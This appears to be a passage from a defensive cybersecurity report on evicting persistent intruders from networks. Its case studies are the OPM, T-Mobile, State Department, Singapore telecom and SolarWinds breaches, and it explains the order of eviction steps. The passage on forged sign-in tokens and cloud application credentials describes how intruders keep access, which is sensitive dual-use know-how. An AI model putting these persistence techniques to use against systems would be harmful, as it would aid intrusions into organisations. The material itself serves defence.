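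Blind spots also limit what a second search can achieve. If a defender misses each foothold 10% of the time purely by chance, a second, independent search cuts the misses to 1% and raises the chance of finding all ten footholds from 35% to 90%. But if a tool cannot inspect an appliance, repeating the search with it will not reveal a foothold inside. If there is a 20% chance that the intruder has a foothold somewhere the tool cannot inspect, the chance of finding everything is at most 80%, however often the defender runs it.

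A second search is therefore most useful when it draws on a different kind of evidence. The FBI told Barracuda's customers to examine their network logs because scanning the gateway alone could miss the compromise. For BRICKSTORM, Yoder and colleagues recommend scanning backups and checking whether any appliance has logged in to Windows machines or contacted the internet for anything other than its manufacturer's updates and crash reports. Before any of this, they recommend listing every appliance in the network, including trial equipment and machines that should have been switched off.

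## Deciding when to expel: act at once or keep watching

A defender who has found some of an intruder's footholds, but probably not all, must decide whether to remove them now or leave them and keep looking. Removing them limits the theft but warns the intruder, who can go quiet and fall back on whatever the defender has missed. Leaving them lets the defender follow the intruder to other accounts and machines, but the theft continues.

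Jeff Wagner, director of security operations at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), weighed these risks in 2014 while the agency secretly monitored an intruder. He later told congressional investigators that by late May "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone", and the danger was now in letting them stay too long (Tucker, 2016, *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack*). OPM expelled that intruder but did not detect another.

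### What each choice gains

Acting at once works best when the intrusion is recent. An intruder who arrived last week has probably set up few footholds and may not yet know which machines matter. Given another month, the intruder can add backup footholds and steal more passwords, all of which the defender must then find or replace.

The argument for watching is that an intruder's activity shows defenders where to look. If the intruder uses a stolen account to log in to a server that nobody suspected, defenders can add that server to the list of systems to check. They can also use the time to prepare clean machines and new accounts, so that they can remove the known footholds at the same time.

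But watching reveals only the footholds that the intruder uses. An intruder who has ten footholds and uses three will expose those three fairly soon but may never expose the other seven, especially if some are dormant, like the BRICKSTORM implant with a timer. The defender therefore tends to learn the most in the first days of watching.

Watching also produces intelligence about the intruder's methods, which may help other victims more than the one whose network is being watched. The Littleton utility left its network exposed for about a month so that federal investigators could keep watching. A government may reasonably want to watch longer than the victim would, since the victim bears most of the losses.

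### Keeping the plan from the intruder

An intruder who controls the directory or the mail server can read the organisation's email, chat, calendars and support tickets. At the think tank that Volexity investigated, the SolarWinds group was copying the email of IT staff, the people who would plan an expulsion.

Responders therefore plan the eviction using phones, laptops and accounts that have never been used on the compromised network and do not rely on its identity provider. An intruder with an administrator's account may be able to read private channels on the company's usual chat system. Few people should know the eviction date. If the victim is a telephone company, ordinary calls and texts may also be unsafe, so the team needs to use encrypted apps or meet in person.

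An intruder may also learn of the plan from the defender's actions, such as resetting one stolen password, blocking one control server or uploading an implant to a public malware-scanning site. Logging in to an infected machine to inspect it is risky too, because the intruder may capture the investigator's password. It is safer to record network traffic, or to copy a virtual machine's disk and examine the copy elsewhere. Some preparations, such as a weekend outage, are too large to hide and need an ordinary explanation like a planned upgrade.

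Secrecy slows the work. It can exclude the administrators who best know what normal activity looks like, and messages sent through unusual channels can look like fraud, as the FBI's first approach to Littleton did.

### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014–2015

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees. In 2014 it also held the files from background investigations for security clearances, which can cover a person's debts, drug use and mental health. The fullest public account of the breach is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff.

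On 20 March 2014, US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. The traffic ran between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m., according to Tucker. The committee calls the intruder Hacker X1. Krebs on Security (2016) recounts that OPM believed it had X1 cornered and chose to watch for counterintelligence purposes. The FBI and the NSA helped with the monitoring.

X1 kept stealing during this period. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) records that X1 copied documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness told the committee that these might include account names, machine names and network addresses. That July, OPM said the stolen material contained no personal information. The documents could still help anyone who later went after the files themselves.

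On 7 May, a second intruder, Hacker X2, logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that did background investigations for OPM. X2 installed malware and created a backdoor. How X2 obtained the credentials is unknown, according to an official timeline described in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

While OPM was watching X1, it did not notice X2. X1 was getting close to the background files and had loaded software that records keystrokes onto the workstations of several database administrators. When OPM discovered this, it stopped watching and moved to expel X1. On 27 May, it carried out a plan it called the "Big Bang", resetting administrators' accounts, building new accounts for compromised users and taking compromised systems offline. The plan removed X1, 68 days after US-CERT's warning, but it did not remove X2, who had been inside for 20 days.

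| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | X2 connects to sensitive servers that support background investigations, and probably reaches OPM's mainframe |
| July–August 2014 | X2 copies the background-investigation files, which cover 21.5 million people |
| December 2014 | X2 copies 4.2 million personnel records, by way of an Interior Department data centre |
| About 26 March 2015 | X2 takes the fingerprints of 5.6 million people |
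| 15 April 2015 | OPM finds the first sign of X2 |

Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer, found the malware 323 days after the Big Bang. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, quotes him in a May 2016 letter from the committee. The malware was contacting a control server from two of OPM's machines and was disguised as part of McAfee's antivirus software. Saulsbury was certain it was malicious because OPM did not use McAfee.

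Within two days, US-CERT had loaded the details into the government's intrusion-detection system and found that the personnel records were at risk too. OPM installed a tool from the security company Cylance on about 13,000 machines. Cylance's chief executive, Stuart McClure, told Dark Reading that the tool found more than 2,000 pieces of malware and two Chinese groups. McClure was describing his own company's product, but the committee also faulted OPM for taking too long to deploy such tools.

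Expelling X1 in March might have saved some of OPM's documents, but it would not have cancelled the valid login that X2 used to get in 48 days after the warning. The committee found that a second login step for remote users would have kept the intruder from continuing to get in. Federal rules had long required one, but OPM adopted it only in early 2015.

OPM's larger mistake was to spend those two months studying one intruder instead of searching the rest of the network. The House Oversight Committee traces activity linked to the theft of the background files back to December 2013, so a wider search might have found something before X2 logged in. But OPM was poorly equipped for a wider search. The committee puts the agency's cybersecurity spending in fiscal 2014 at $7 million, compared with $88 million at the Department of Agriculture.

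The committee concluded that the two intrusions were probably connected and possibly coordinated. X2's backdoor was either a foothold that OPM missed in a single operation or the work of a separate intruder, whom OPM could not have found by watching X1 for any length of time. Cummings declined to support the report, calling some of its criticism unfair and its treatment of contractors inadequate, and OPM disagreed with much of it. Their reported objections concern blame and OPM's later improvements, not the dates.

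*Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (Nextgov, 2016) quotes the committee's staff as writing that, because of OPM's poor logs, nobody will ever know for certain which documents the intruders took. The CIA withdrew a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing after the breach, according to a Washington Post report cited by Krebs on Security. The agency ran its own background checks, so China could have identified its officers by looking for embassy staff who were missing from OPM's files.

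### T-Mobile, 2024

T-Mobile chose to act quickly, according to an August 2026 Bloomberg report that drew on Jeff Simon, then the company's security chief and now its chief information officer. The company was already on guard after a 2023 breach exposed the data of 37 million customers. *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that T-Mobile's months of searching ended when its security team noticed unusual activity on an internal system.

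The decisive clue was a router in a California data centre that seemed to be communicating with another T-Mobile device, but staff found it switched off. They traced the traffic to a different provider's router in Chicago, which the intruders had disguised as the California one (PhoneArena, 2026). The device it was contacting was in a data centre near T-Mobile's headquarters in Bellevue. On a November night, Simon and colleagues drove to that data centre and cut the device's cable with scissors, although they could have disconnected it remotely. The cable now hangs in a frame at headquarters, according to OODA Loop's *T-Mobile Cyber Staff Chopped Cable After Finding Chinese Hack*.

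By acting quickly, T-Mobile gave up the chance to learn more about the intruders. When it later examined the router in isolation, they were long gone and it could discover little. That mattered less than it would have at OPM, because other carriers and security companies were already sharing what they knew about Salt Typhoon. In an interview republished by Insurance Journal (2024), Simon told Bloomberg that some of the commands on T-Mobile's routers were already associated with the group.

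Those commands are also the best evidence that the company caught the intrusion early. The intruders used them to probe the structure of the network, as intruders do before they know where the valuable data is. Unnamed people familiar with the breach gave a similar account in another Bloomberg report, carried by Insurance Journal (2024), saying the intruders had reached a limited number of devices at the network's edge and had not accessed customer data. They did not say when the break-in happened, so "early" refers to how far the intruders had got, not how long they had been inside.

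Early detection may not be the whole explanation. Simon also credited T-Mobile's newer 5G network, which has little contact with the older equipment that other carriers still run. One company's experience is not enough to show how much each factor contributed.

Nearly all of this comes from T-Mobile or people close to it. The insiders were highly confident that the intruders' method of access was gone, but closing one route into the network does not rule out other footholds. In its own security report, published in late 2026, T-Mobile says its defences confined the intruders to network devices. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) notes that the report has too little technical detail for outsiders to reconstruct the attack or verify its extent. The report also dates the attacks on US carriers to between late 2024 and early 2025, although the US investigation had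 begun in the spring of 2024.

### A rule for when to stop watching

A simple calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let q be the chance that an expulsion today would miss at least one foothold, L the loss that a missed foothold would cause, and d the loss from each further day of theft. Another day of watching is worthwhile while

(q today − q tomorrow) × L > d.

Suppose L is 100 and d is 1, in any unit. If another day of watching would cut the chance of a miss from 40% to 38%, it prevents an expected loss of 2 and causes a loss of 1, so the defender should keep watching. If it would cut the chance by only half a percentage point, it prevents an expected loss of 0.5 and still causes a loss of 1, so the defender should act. The break-even point is d divided by L, here a fall of one percentage point a day.

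Now suppose the chance of a miss starts at 40% and shrinks each day by a twentieth of its current value. It falls two percentage points on the first day and by less each day after that.

| Days of watching | Chance of a miss | Loss from theft | Expected loss from a miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 7 | 28% | 7 | 28 | 35 |
| 14 | 20% | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| 28 | 10% | 28 | 10 | 38 |
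| 68 | 1% | 68 | 1 | 69 |

With these invented figures, the best time to act is after 14 days, when the defender still has about a one-in-five chance of missing something. Waiting for near certainty, which takes about as long as OPM watched X1, is far worse than expelling the intruder on the first day. The pattern holds whenever theft continues and the defender learns less each day than the day before.

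Blind spots shorten the time a defender should keep watching. Suppose 10 points of the initial 40% chance of a miss come from footholds that the defender's tools cannot see. Watching can reduce only the other 30 points, so under the rule the defender should stop after eight days, when the chance of a miss is 30%.

The rule covers only the next day, so it can mislead a defender who is waiting for better equipment. If new sensors will arrive in five days and cut the chance of a miss from 40% to 25%, waiting reduces the expected loss by 15 and adds 5, even though the defender learns nothing in the first four days. The defender should compare the benefit and harm of the whole wait.

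Nobody can measure q directly, but defenders can count the new footholds they find each day. Several days in a row without a new one suggests that watching has stopped helping. Even then, q may still be high, as it was at OPM.

### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation assumes that theft does roughly the same harm each day. That may be true of an intruder who copies new emails every week, but not of one who can take the most valuable item all at once, such as a database of fingerprints or the weights of an AI model. Defenders who watch such an intruder for 30 days may lose almost nothing until the last day, when they lose nearly everything.

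If such an item is worth 1,000 and the intruder has a 2% chance of reaching it on any given day, the expected daily loss rises by 20. L rises too, because a missed foothold could lead to the same theft later. The answer then depends heavily on the 2% figure, which is a guess. It is safer to move the item out of reach before watching further, even if that might alert the intruder.

Where that is impossible, the defender can decide in advance what event will end the watching. At OPM, that event was the appearance of the keystroke recorders, and the agency expelled X1 before it reached the background files. But this works only against an intruder the defender can see.

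The rule also fails when the intruder can destroy systems. An intruder who notices the surveillance, or a half-finished expulsion, might wipe servers or interfere with physical equipment, which could do far more harm than theft. With a group like Volt Typhoon, the defender should first cut the connections to pumps, valves and switches, and only then consider watching the office network. Littleton came to no harm while investigators watched, but we can't tell from one good outcome whether the risk was small.

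## Carrying out the removal in the right order

Defenders expelling an intruder have to remove some footholds while others still work. If they take the steps in the wrong order, one step can undo another or expose a new password to the intruder. Jermaine Roebuck, who works on threat hunting at CISA, said in 2025 that organisations struggle with the "correct sequencing" of an eviction.

CISA's May 2021 guidance for victims of the SolarWinds campaign sets out the full sequence of steps for removing the intruders. CISA told federal agencies where the intruders had moved beyond Orion to complete every step in the order listed by 16 July, or within 90 days if they discovered such activity later. It cited no comparison of clean-ups done in different orders, so the case for its order rests on how the systems work.

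### Preparing while still connected

Defenders first work out which systems trust each other. Any machine that shares accounts or a trust relationship with the affected Orion server belongs in the same clean-up. If defenders leave one out, the intruder can use it to get back into the rest. If the intruder has administrator credentials or has forged login tokens, CISA warns that fixing individual machines and accounts will probably fail and says a full rebuild is often safest.

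Mandiant warned in a 2012 white paper that when responders remove only the compromised machines they know about, they feel they have succeeded, but the intruder learns which malware they recognise and keeps access through whatever they missed.

To prepare for the later steps, defenders also list the network's connections to the internet and record the setting that matches cloud accounts to office accounts. They will need that setting when they separate the two and later rejoin them. CISA also has them tighten firewall rules at this stage. An intruder might notice that, so it makes sense to leave the most visible changes until just before the disconnection.

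### Several days offline

The eviction itself starts with disconnecting the network from the internet, for three to five days by CISA's estimate. This stops the intruder from directing most implants, watching the clean-up or planting anything new.

A defender who stays connected during the clean-up has to clean machines faster than the intruder spreads. *No Easy Breach* (Dunwoody, 2016) describes an intruder who compromised 10 systems a day in a network of about 100,000 machines. At that rate, a five-day clean-up could end with 50 newly compromised machines.

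Cutting the connection too early is also a mistake. Defenders who have not mapped their network links may miss one, which would warn the intruder without cutting off their access. They may also shut down a service that people depend on. Disconnecting does not remove the implant, so an agency that reconnects without doing the remaining steps has gained very little.

### The master ticket key

When someone logs in to a Windows network, a domain controller issues a digital ticket, which the person's computer sends to other servers in place of a password. Domain controllers protect these tickets with the key of an account called krbtgt. An intruder who has copied the directory's database has that key and can forge a ticket for any user, including an administrator. Changing the user's password does not stop the forgery, because the intruder does not need the password to forge a ticket.

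Defenders must change the krbtgt password twice. According to CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025), the account keeps its two most recent passwords. After one reset, the stolen password is still stored, and domain controllers accept tickets made with it until a second reset removes it.

The second reset has to wait until the first has reached every domain controller, which can take a long time in a large network. Microsoft advises administrators to check that each controller has received the new key. If they rush, they invalidate every ticket in use and may leave the controllers out of sync. The *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* from FRSecure, a security consultancy, warns that they may then have to restart servers to get logins working, which can destroy evidence. It advises against two rapid resets even in an emergency.

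This wait is one reason to start the resets early. Starting early is risky, though, because an undiscovered implant on a domain controller could copy the new key and send it out after the network reconnects. Defenders who later find such an implant would have to reset the key again.

### Laptops that were switched off

CISA tells defenders to keep every computer that needs changes switched on for as long as possible during the eviction. Each computer in the directory has its own password, and SpecterOps' *Domain of Thrones* explains that the computer itself starts the password change. This normally happens every 30 days. CISA tells defenders to shorten the interval to two or three days during an eviction, so that computers replace their passwords while the network is offline.

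A laptop that is switched off for the week keeps its old password and any implant it had, and misses the new security settings. When its owner turns it on two weeks later, the intruder may have a foothold in a network that everyone believes is clean. Remote work makes this worse because a laptop at home may be unable to reach the office network during the outage, even if it is on. CISA suggests confining such machines to a small, isolated part of the network until defenders have updated and checked them.

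### Removing implants and reloading machines

Defenders can remove the implants they know about while they wait for the key resets. They should leave routers and other network devices until the resets finish, because restarting a router could interrupt the domain controllers as they copy the new key to each other.

Defenders then compare each device's software with the manufacturer's known good values and, if possible, reload the software and restart the device. They also have to inspect the settings the device loads at startup, or the restart may bring back a change the intruder made. Some implants on network devices can survive even a reload.

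Defenders next reimage any computer the intruder altered, which means erasing it and installing a standard copy of its software. CISA says they may not need to reimage a computer if the intruder only read data on it. Skipping those computers saves a great deal of work, but investigators must be able to tell which ones were altered, and that is harder when the intruder deletes logs.

### Replacing the secrets

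Defenders change most passwords only after this, because an administrator who types a new password on a compromised machine may reveal it to the intruder. At OPM, the intruder had put keystroke recorders on database administrators' workstations. CISA therefore tells administrators to move to dedicated machines and new accounts first. Mandiant's *Step By Step Through Enterprise Password Resets* likewise places the organisation-wide reset in the eradication phase, after containment.

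The list of secrets to replace covers every user and administrator, the accounts that programs use to log in to other programs, the local administrator account on each computer, and the keys on network devices. Staff who log in with a smartcard are easy to overlook, but the directory still holds a scrambled password for each of them, which an intruder can use without the card. Defenders also remove any second-step login device that nobody can account for, since an intruder may have registered it.

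Changing this many credentials breaks programs that nobody remembered to update, and they keep trying their old passwords. CISA tells defenders to watch for failed logins after they change the credentials on network devices. Some will come from equipment that the change broke, but a few might come from the intruder trying a stolen password.

### Separating the cloud from the office

Cleaning the office network does not remove the access an intruder has set up in the cloud. The cloud may also accept logins authenticated by the office network, and an intruder who has that network's token-signing key can forge them. CISA tells defenders to cut the link between the office network and the cloud, and to create administrator accounts that exist only in the cloud.

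Once those accounts are secure, defenders cancel every existing login token. If they cancel the tokens earlier, an intruder who still controls an administrator's account can log in and get a new one. After cancelling the tokens, defenders confirm that no office account has administrative power in the cloud, and check applications and mailboxes for changes the intruder made.

### Reconnecting

Defenders restart all servers and workstations, check that every task is complete on each system, and take any unfinished machine off the network. They then tell the organisation's leaders what remains undone and how much risk is left. The leaders decide whether to reconnect, weighing the risk of restoring the link that any remaining implant needs against the disruption of another day offline.

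Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, wrote in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* that the sequence would help to "reduce the likelihood" that the intruder kept a foothold, but CISA did not promise that it would work.

Over the next 60 days or so, the organisation limits what a returning intruder could do. It gives administrators high privileges only for short periods, allows them to use remote desktop only from approved machines, and cuts domain controllers off from the internet wherever possible. Never making these changes leaves the intruder's old routes open. CISA expects the changes to disrupt normal work and tells agencies to plan for things breaking, which is a good reason not to attempt them all during the outage.

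### The State Department and the White House, 2014–2015

In October 2014, the White House confirmed that hackers had breached its unclassified network. Its response was limited. According to a Washington Post account quoted in NPR's *Reports* (2014), some staff had to change their passwords and lost VPN access for a while, but email kept working with minor delays. An official said in ABC News' *Hackers Breach White House's Unclassified Computer Network* (2014) that some of the defenders' actions had caused temporary outages.

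The State Department went further and shut down its entire unclassified email system worldwide late on Friday 14 November, according to *State Department shuts down email system after suspected hacker attack* (Lee, 2014). Officials presented this as part of a scheduled outage. A former official later called that a "cover story" to avoid warning the intruders, in a Washington Post account reprinted in Atlantic Council's *It Took 'Hand to Hand' Cyber Combat*. The cover story did not last long, because by Sunday a senior official had told Lee about "activity of concern" in the system.

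The intruders fought back. In March 2017, Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the NSA, described the removal as "hand-to-hand combat within a network". In Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017), he said that whenever the defenders cut the malware's link to its control server, the intruders set up a new one, and that this went on for about 24 hours. Ledgett named neither the victim nor the country and placed the fight in 2015. The NSA later corrected the year to 2014 but would not discuss anything else, according to Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017). Other current and former officials told the Post that the intruders worked for a Russian spy agency and that the victim was the State Department.

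The defenders had help that almost no other victim could expect. The NSA could see the intruders preparing their next moves. An allied intelligence agency had hacked the intruders' computers and the security cameras in their workspace. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant identified the ally as the Netherlands in *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*.

Even so, it is doubtful that they removed the intruders that November. The Post reported that the defenders "prevailed", but three months after the breach became public, people familiar with the investigation told the Wall Street Journal that signs of the hackers remained on the department's computers. *State Dept. has yet to clear its computer network of hackers* (Beech, 2015) relayed their account that each time investigators blocked a tool, the intruders altered it slightly and tried again.

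On 13 March 2015 the State Department took large parts of its email offline again. *State Dept. Shuts Down Email After Cyber Attack* (ABC News, 2015) called this "a final attempt" to remove the malware. *State Dept unclassified computer network back online* (Lee, 2015) reported that service was back by the following Tuesday. In April, officials told CNN it was still unclear whether the hackers had gone. According to *U.S. officials say Russians hacked White House computer system* (Hackett, 2015), the officials also believed the hackers had got into the White House computer system through a hijacked State Department email account.

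The Post and the Journal may both be right, if the defenders won the 24-hour fight but missed a foothold, or if the intruders broke in again. No public evidence shows which happened. But the intruders could replace a control channel only while some route to the internet stayed open, and in November officials described an outage that affected only some internet-linked systems. CISA's 2021 sequence begins by closing the routes to the internet.

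### Singapore's four telephone companies

Singapore's government ran a much longer operation without taking its networks offline. On 18 July 2025 it disclosed that a group called UNC3886 was attacking critical infrastructure, but withheld the details to protect the response. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published those details on 9 February 2026 in *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026). The group had targeted all four major telecom operators (M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub), which detected the activity themselves and reported it.

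The intruders got past one operator's firewall by exploiting a flaw that had no fix. They also used rootkits to hide, so defenders had to check the networks comprehensively. More than 100 people from six government agencies worked with the operators for over 11 months.

The government says the intruders took a small amount of technical data, probably about the networks themselves. In one case they gained limited access to critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt services. There was no evidence that they reached customer records. Defenders closed the intruders' access points and expanded monitoring, and the government warned that the group might try to get back in.

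Singapore did not claim to have evicted the attackers. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, said that the operation had "managed, for now, to limit the attackers' activities" and that such groups would keep trying to "regain a firmer foothold". That wording leaves open whether the attackers still had a weaker foothold. A later summary, Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape*, also describes the containment as successful. It calls the intrusion "attempted", although the February statement says the group got into parts of the networks.

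All of this comes from the government that ran the operation. Its caution about the result makes the account more believable, but outsiders cannot check whether the defenders found every access point.

### Who can go offline

A government office can usually cope with several days offline. Staff lose email and public services slow down, but the office can catch up afterwards. The State Department twice managed for days without much of its unclassified email, although it did not disconnect its whole network from the internet.

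A telephone company sells connections, so cutting off its network shuts down the business. Teo warned that disruption to telecoms could spread to banking, transport and medical services. Hospitals also have to keep working. They can use paper for a while, but treatment becomes slower and riskier if staff cannot see patients' records or test results.

Power companies that prepare for it have a better option, which is to run the systems that control electricity separately from everything else while they clean the office network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages critical infrastructure operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months without interrupting essential services. CISA launched a similar programme in 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that the programme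 assumes an intruder is already inside the operational network.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance with CISA and other agencies, describes how an imaginary electricity transmission company could disconnect its control systems in stages. The company first blocks remote workers from reaching those systems, then blocks office staff. Next it cuts every link between the office and control networks, then the less important links to neighbouring operators. Finally, it isolates the control systems completely.

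A company cannot improvise this isolation during an intrusion if both networks share a directory, backups or routers. Isolation also doesn't remove any foothold the intruders already have in the control systems. Once isolated, those systems may miss security updates, and staff who carry files in on USB drives may bring in new malware.

CISA allows victims to disconnect just part of a network if they can identify every compromised machine and account with internet access. That is hardest when the intruder is using many stolen accounts.

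An operator that must stay online therefore has to clean one section at a time, while the intruder may still be active in the others. Until every section is clean, the operator has at best contained the intruder, who can watch the work and prepare for the next stage. Each cleaned section must have its own passwords and administrators, and no trusted connection to uncleaned sections, or the intruder can move back in. Any secret that the operator replaces early but uses in an uncleaned section will need replacing again.

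## Taking back control of logins: SolarWinds and forged sign-in tokens

The SolarWinds intruders stole digital keys that identity providers use to sign every login they approve. An intruder with a copy of such a key can enter the organisation's cloud services as any employee. If defenders overlook the key, the intruder can still do this from their own computer, even after defenders have rebuilt every machine in the office.

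### From a software update to the cloud

The intruders were inside SolarWinds by about January 2019, and the company never established how they got in. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, they used stolen credentials to study its email and software development systems for at least nine months. In October 2019, about five months before the first malicious updates, they did a trial run of inserting code into Orion.

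The intruders inserted their code while an automated system was turning Orion's source code, the text that programmers write and review, into the finished product. They left the stored source code unchanged, so a programmer who reread it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished product with its own certificate, which marked it as genuine.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but in May 2021 SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update. Some news reports had mistaken the larger figure for the number of victims. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers with no internet access. In most of the remaining cases, the implant contacted an internet domain and the intruders did not follow up. SecurityWeek reported that the US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine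 federal agencies as victims. By either estimate, the intruders pursued fewer than 1% of those who downloaded the update.

This let CISA set different rules for different networks. Where the implant had only made first contact, the owner could rebuild Orion and start using it again. Where the intruders had followed up, the owner had to assume that they had compromised the wider environment. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* also puts in the second group networks where the implant's traffic had suddenly stopped before 14 December 2020 without any defender blocking it, because the intruders might have switched to another way in.

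In some cases, the intruders moved from the office network to Microsoft 365, Microsoft's cloud service for email and documents. Mandiant's *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29* warns that no formal security boundary separates the two, so an intrusion in one often calls for a full review of the other.

FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, was itself a victim of the campaign and uncovered it by following up an alert. In late November 2020, the alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People routinely do this when they buy a new phone, but this employee hadn't registered one. More than 100 FireEye employees then worked almost round the clock on the investigation, according to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (Mandia, 2021). The company announced the breach on 8 December, before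 it knew how the intruders had got in. Its analysts eventually took the Orion software apart and found the implant. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

FireEye also found a way to make the implant shut down, and triggered it with help from Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told Congress that this did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered. If they had stolen a victim's signing key, they no longer needed Orion to get back in.

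### A normal federated login

Many organisations run their own identity provider on an office server, often with a Microsoft product called Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). When an employee of such an organisation opens their email in Microsoft 365, the login goes through these steps:

1. The employee's browser asks Microsoft 365 for the mailbox.
2. Microsoft 365 redirects the browser to the employer's AD FS server.
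3. The AD FS server checks the employee's password and, if the employer requires it, a second factor such as a code from a phone.
4. The server writes a SAML token, a statement of who the employee is and how they logged in, and signs it.
5. The browser passes the token to Microsoft 365, which checks it and opens the mailbox.

The AD FS server signs each token with a private key that should never leave the server. Microsoft 365 holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. It also checks that the token comes from the expected provider, has not expired and names a real user. It does not confirm with the AD FS server that the server issued the token, because the signature is supposed to prove that. The security of every service that relies on these signatures therefore depends on keeping the private key secret.

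### What a stolen signing key allows

An intruder needs high-level access to copy the key, usually administrative control of the AD FS server. The SolarWinds intruders had gained that access inside the office network. With the key, they could write and sign tokens on a computer anywhere. They also needed each user's identifier, which any account in the organisation can look up.

An intruder with a forged token skips to the last step of the login. The office server takes no part, so the intruder doesn't need a password. The intruder doesn't need a second factor either, because the forged token can state that the user has already completed it. Microsoft 365 finds a valid signature and opens the mailbox. The intruder can sign in as a different employee the next day.

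Mandiant notes that an intruder who has copied the key and the list of identifiers once can impersonate anyone in the organisation, even after people change their passwords. Removing the malware does not stop this either, because the intruder is using a copy of the key held elsewhere. By default, AD FS replaces its key about once a year, which would eventually make a stolen key useless, but an intruder still in the office network can copy the new one.

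The security company CyberArk described this method in 2017 and named it Golden SAML. It resembles forging directory tickets with a stolen krbtgt key, but it also gives access to cloud services. CyberArk stressed that the method exploits no software flaw, so there is nothing to patch.

Forging sign-in tokens is rare. In a post from around 2025, Microsoft said its response teams had reported 20 such attacks on fewer than ten customers in two years, while the company was blocking more than 7,000 password attacks every second. The true number is probably higher, because forged tokens are hard to notice. Microsoft also points out that an intruder who can steal the signing key can probably already reach whatever they want. Forging tokens makes their access much harder to detect.

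### Trusts and applications that the intruder adds

An intruder who controls the cloud's administrator account can also add their own identity provider to those that Microsoft 365 trusts to confirm users' identities. They can then sign tokens with their own key, so replacing the organisation's key does not stop them. CISA believed that an intruder had done this in an incident it handled, and warned that such logins can take place entirely outside the victim's known systems, where the victim may not see them.

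The intruders also used cloud applications. A program that archives email, for instance, may have permission to read every mailbox. It logs in with its own password or certificate, without a person entering a code. One application can have several of these credentials, and the SolarWinds intruders added extra ones to applications that victims already used. The applications kept working as before, and the intruders could now read mail through an approved program, which CISA says leaves little evidence.

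CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* describes intruders who sometimes created a temporary application, used it to add permissions to an existing one, and may then have deleted it. If they did, a defender who reviewed only the current list of applications would not see the one that had made the change.

These additions can keep working after defenders replace the stolen signing key. An intruder can forge one token for an administrator, use it to attach a credential to a mail application, and then rely on that credential instead of forging more tokens.

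Mandiant also found that the intruders had changed the permissions on some mail folders so that any account in the organisation could read them. They had also broken into companies that manage other organisations' cloud services and used those companies' existing access.

### Replacing the key

Replacing the signing key once is not enough. Microsoft's cloud accepts the previous key as well as the current one, so that a routine change doesn't lock everyone out. In the table, A is the stolen key, and B and C are its replacements.

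| Stage | Keys that Microsoft's cloud may accept |
|---|---|
| Before the repair | A |
| After one replacement | B and A |
| After two replacements | C and B |

After one replacement, the intruder may still be able to forge tokens with the stolen key. The second replacement removes that key, so Mandiant recommends making the two in quick succession rather than spacing them out like the krbtgt resets.

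Microsoft 365 often shares its AD FS server with other services, such as travel booking, timesheets and file storage, and each service keeps its own copy of the server's public key. Some fetch a new key automatically, but administrators have to send it to others by hand. Until a service has the new key, its users may be unable to log in, and Microsoft's *Emergency rotation of the AD FS certificates* warns of such outages. A service that still trusts the old key could also admit the intruder. Microsoft's guide tells administrators to delete the old key from the server, because it can still be used. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* (2025) adds a final check that the compromised key no longer appears in the cloud's settings.

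### The rest of the repair

Defenders next list every identity provider and domain that the cloud trusts and remove any that nobody can account for. They do the same for each application's credentials and permissions. An intruder's credential may look much like one that a supplier added years ago, so replacing every credential is safer than trying to pick out the bad ones. Replacing them all takes longer, though, and can break applications whose owners have left.

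Defenders also have to end live sessions. After a login, Microsoft's cloud gives the user's device a refresh token, which lets the device renew its access without going back to the identity provider. An intruder who has logged in with a forged SAML token may hold one too, and replacing the signing key does not cancel it. Defenders therefore revoke every refresh token, and all employees have to log in again on their phones and computers.

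An intruder with a stolen office key cannot impersonate the cloud-only administrator accounts in CISA's sequence, because those accounts do not accept sign-in tokens from the office identity provider. Microsoft also tells defenders to do the repair from devices built from a clean source.

### Why the office comes first

CISA puts the cloud repair after most of the work on the office network, and Mandiant also starts with the office network, because the AD FS server there stores the key. Suppose a team replaces the key twice on Monday but does not remove the implant on the AD FS server until Thursday. On Tuesday the intruder copies the new key. The intruder can still log in as anyone, even though the team followed the replacement instructions and its checks show that the old key is gone.

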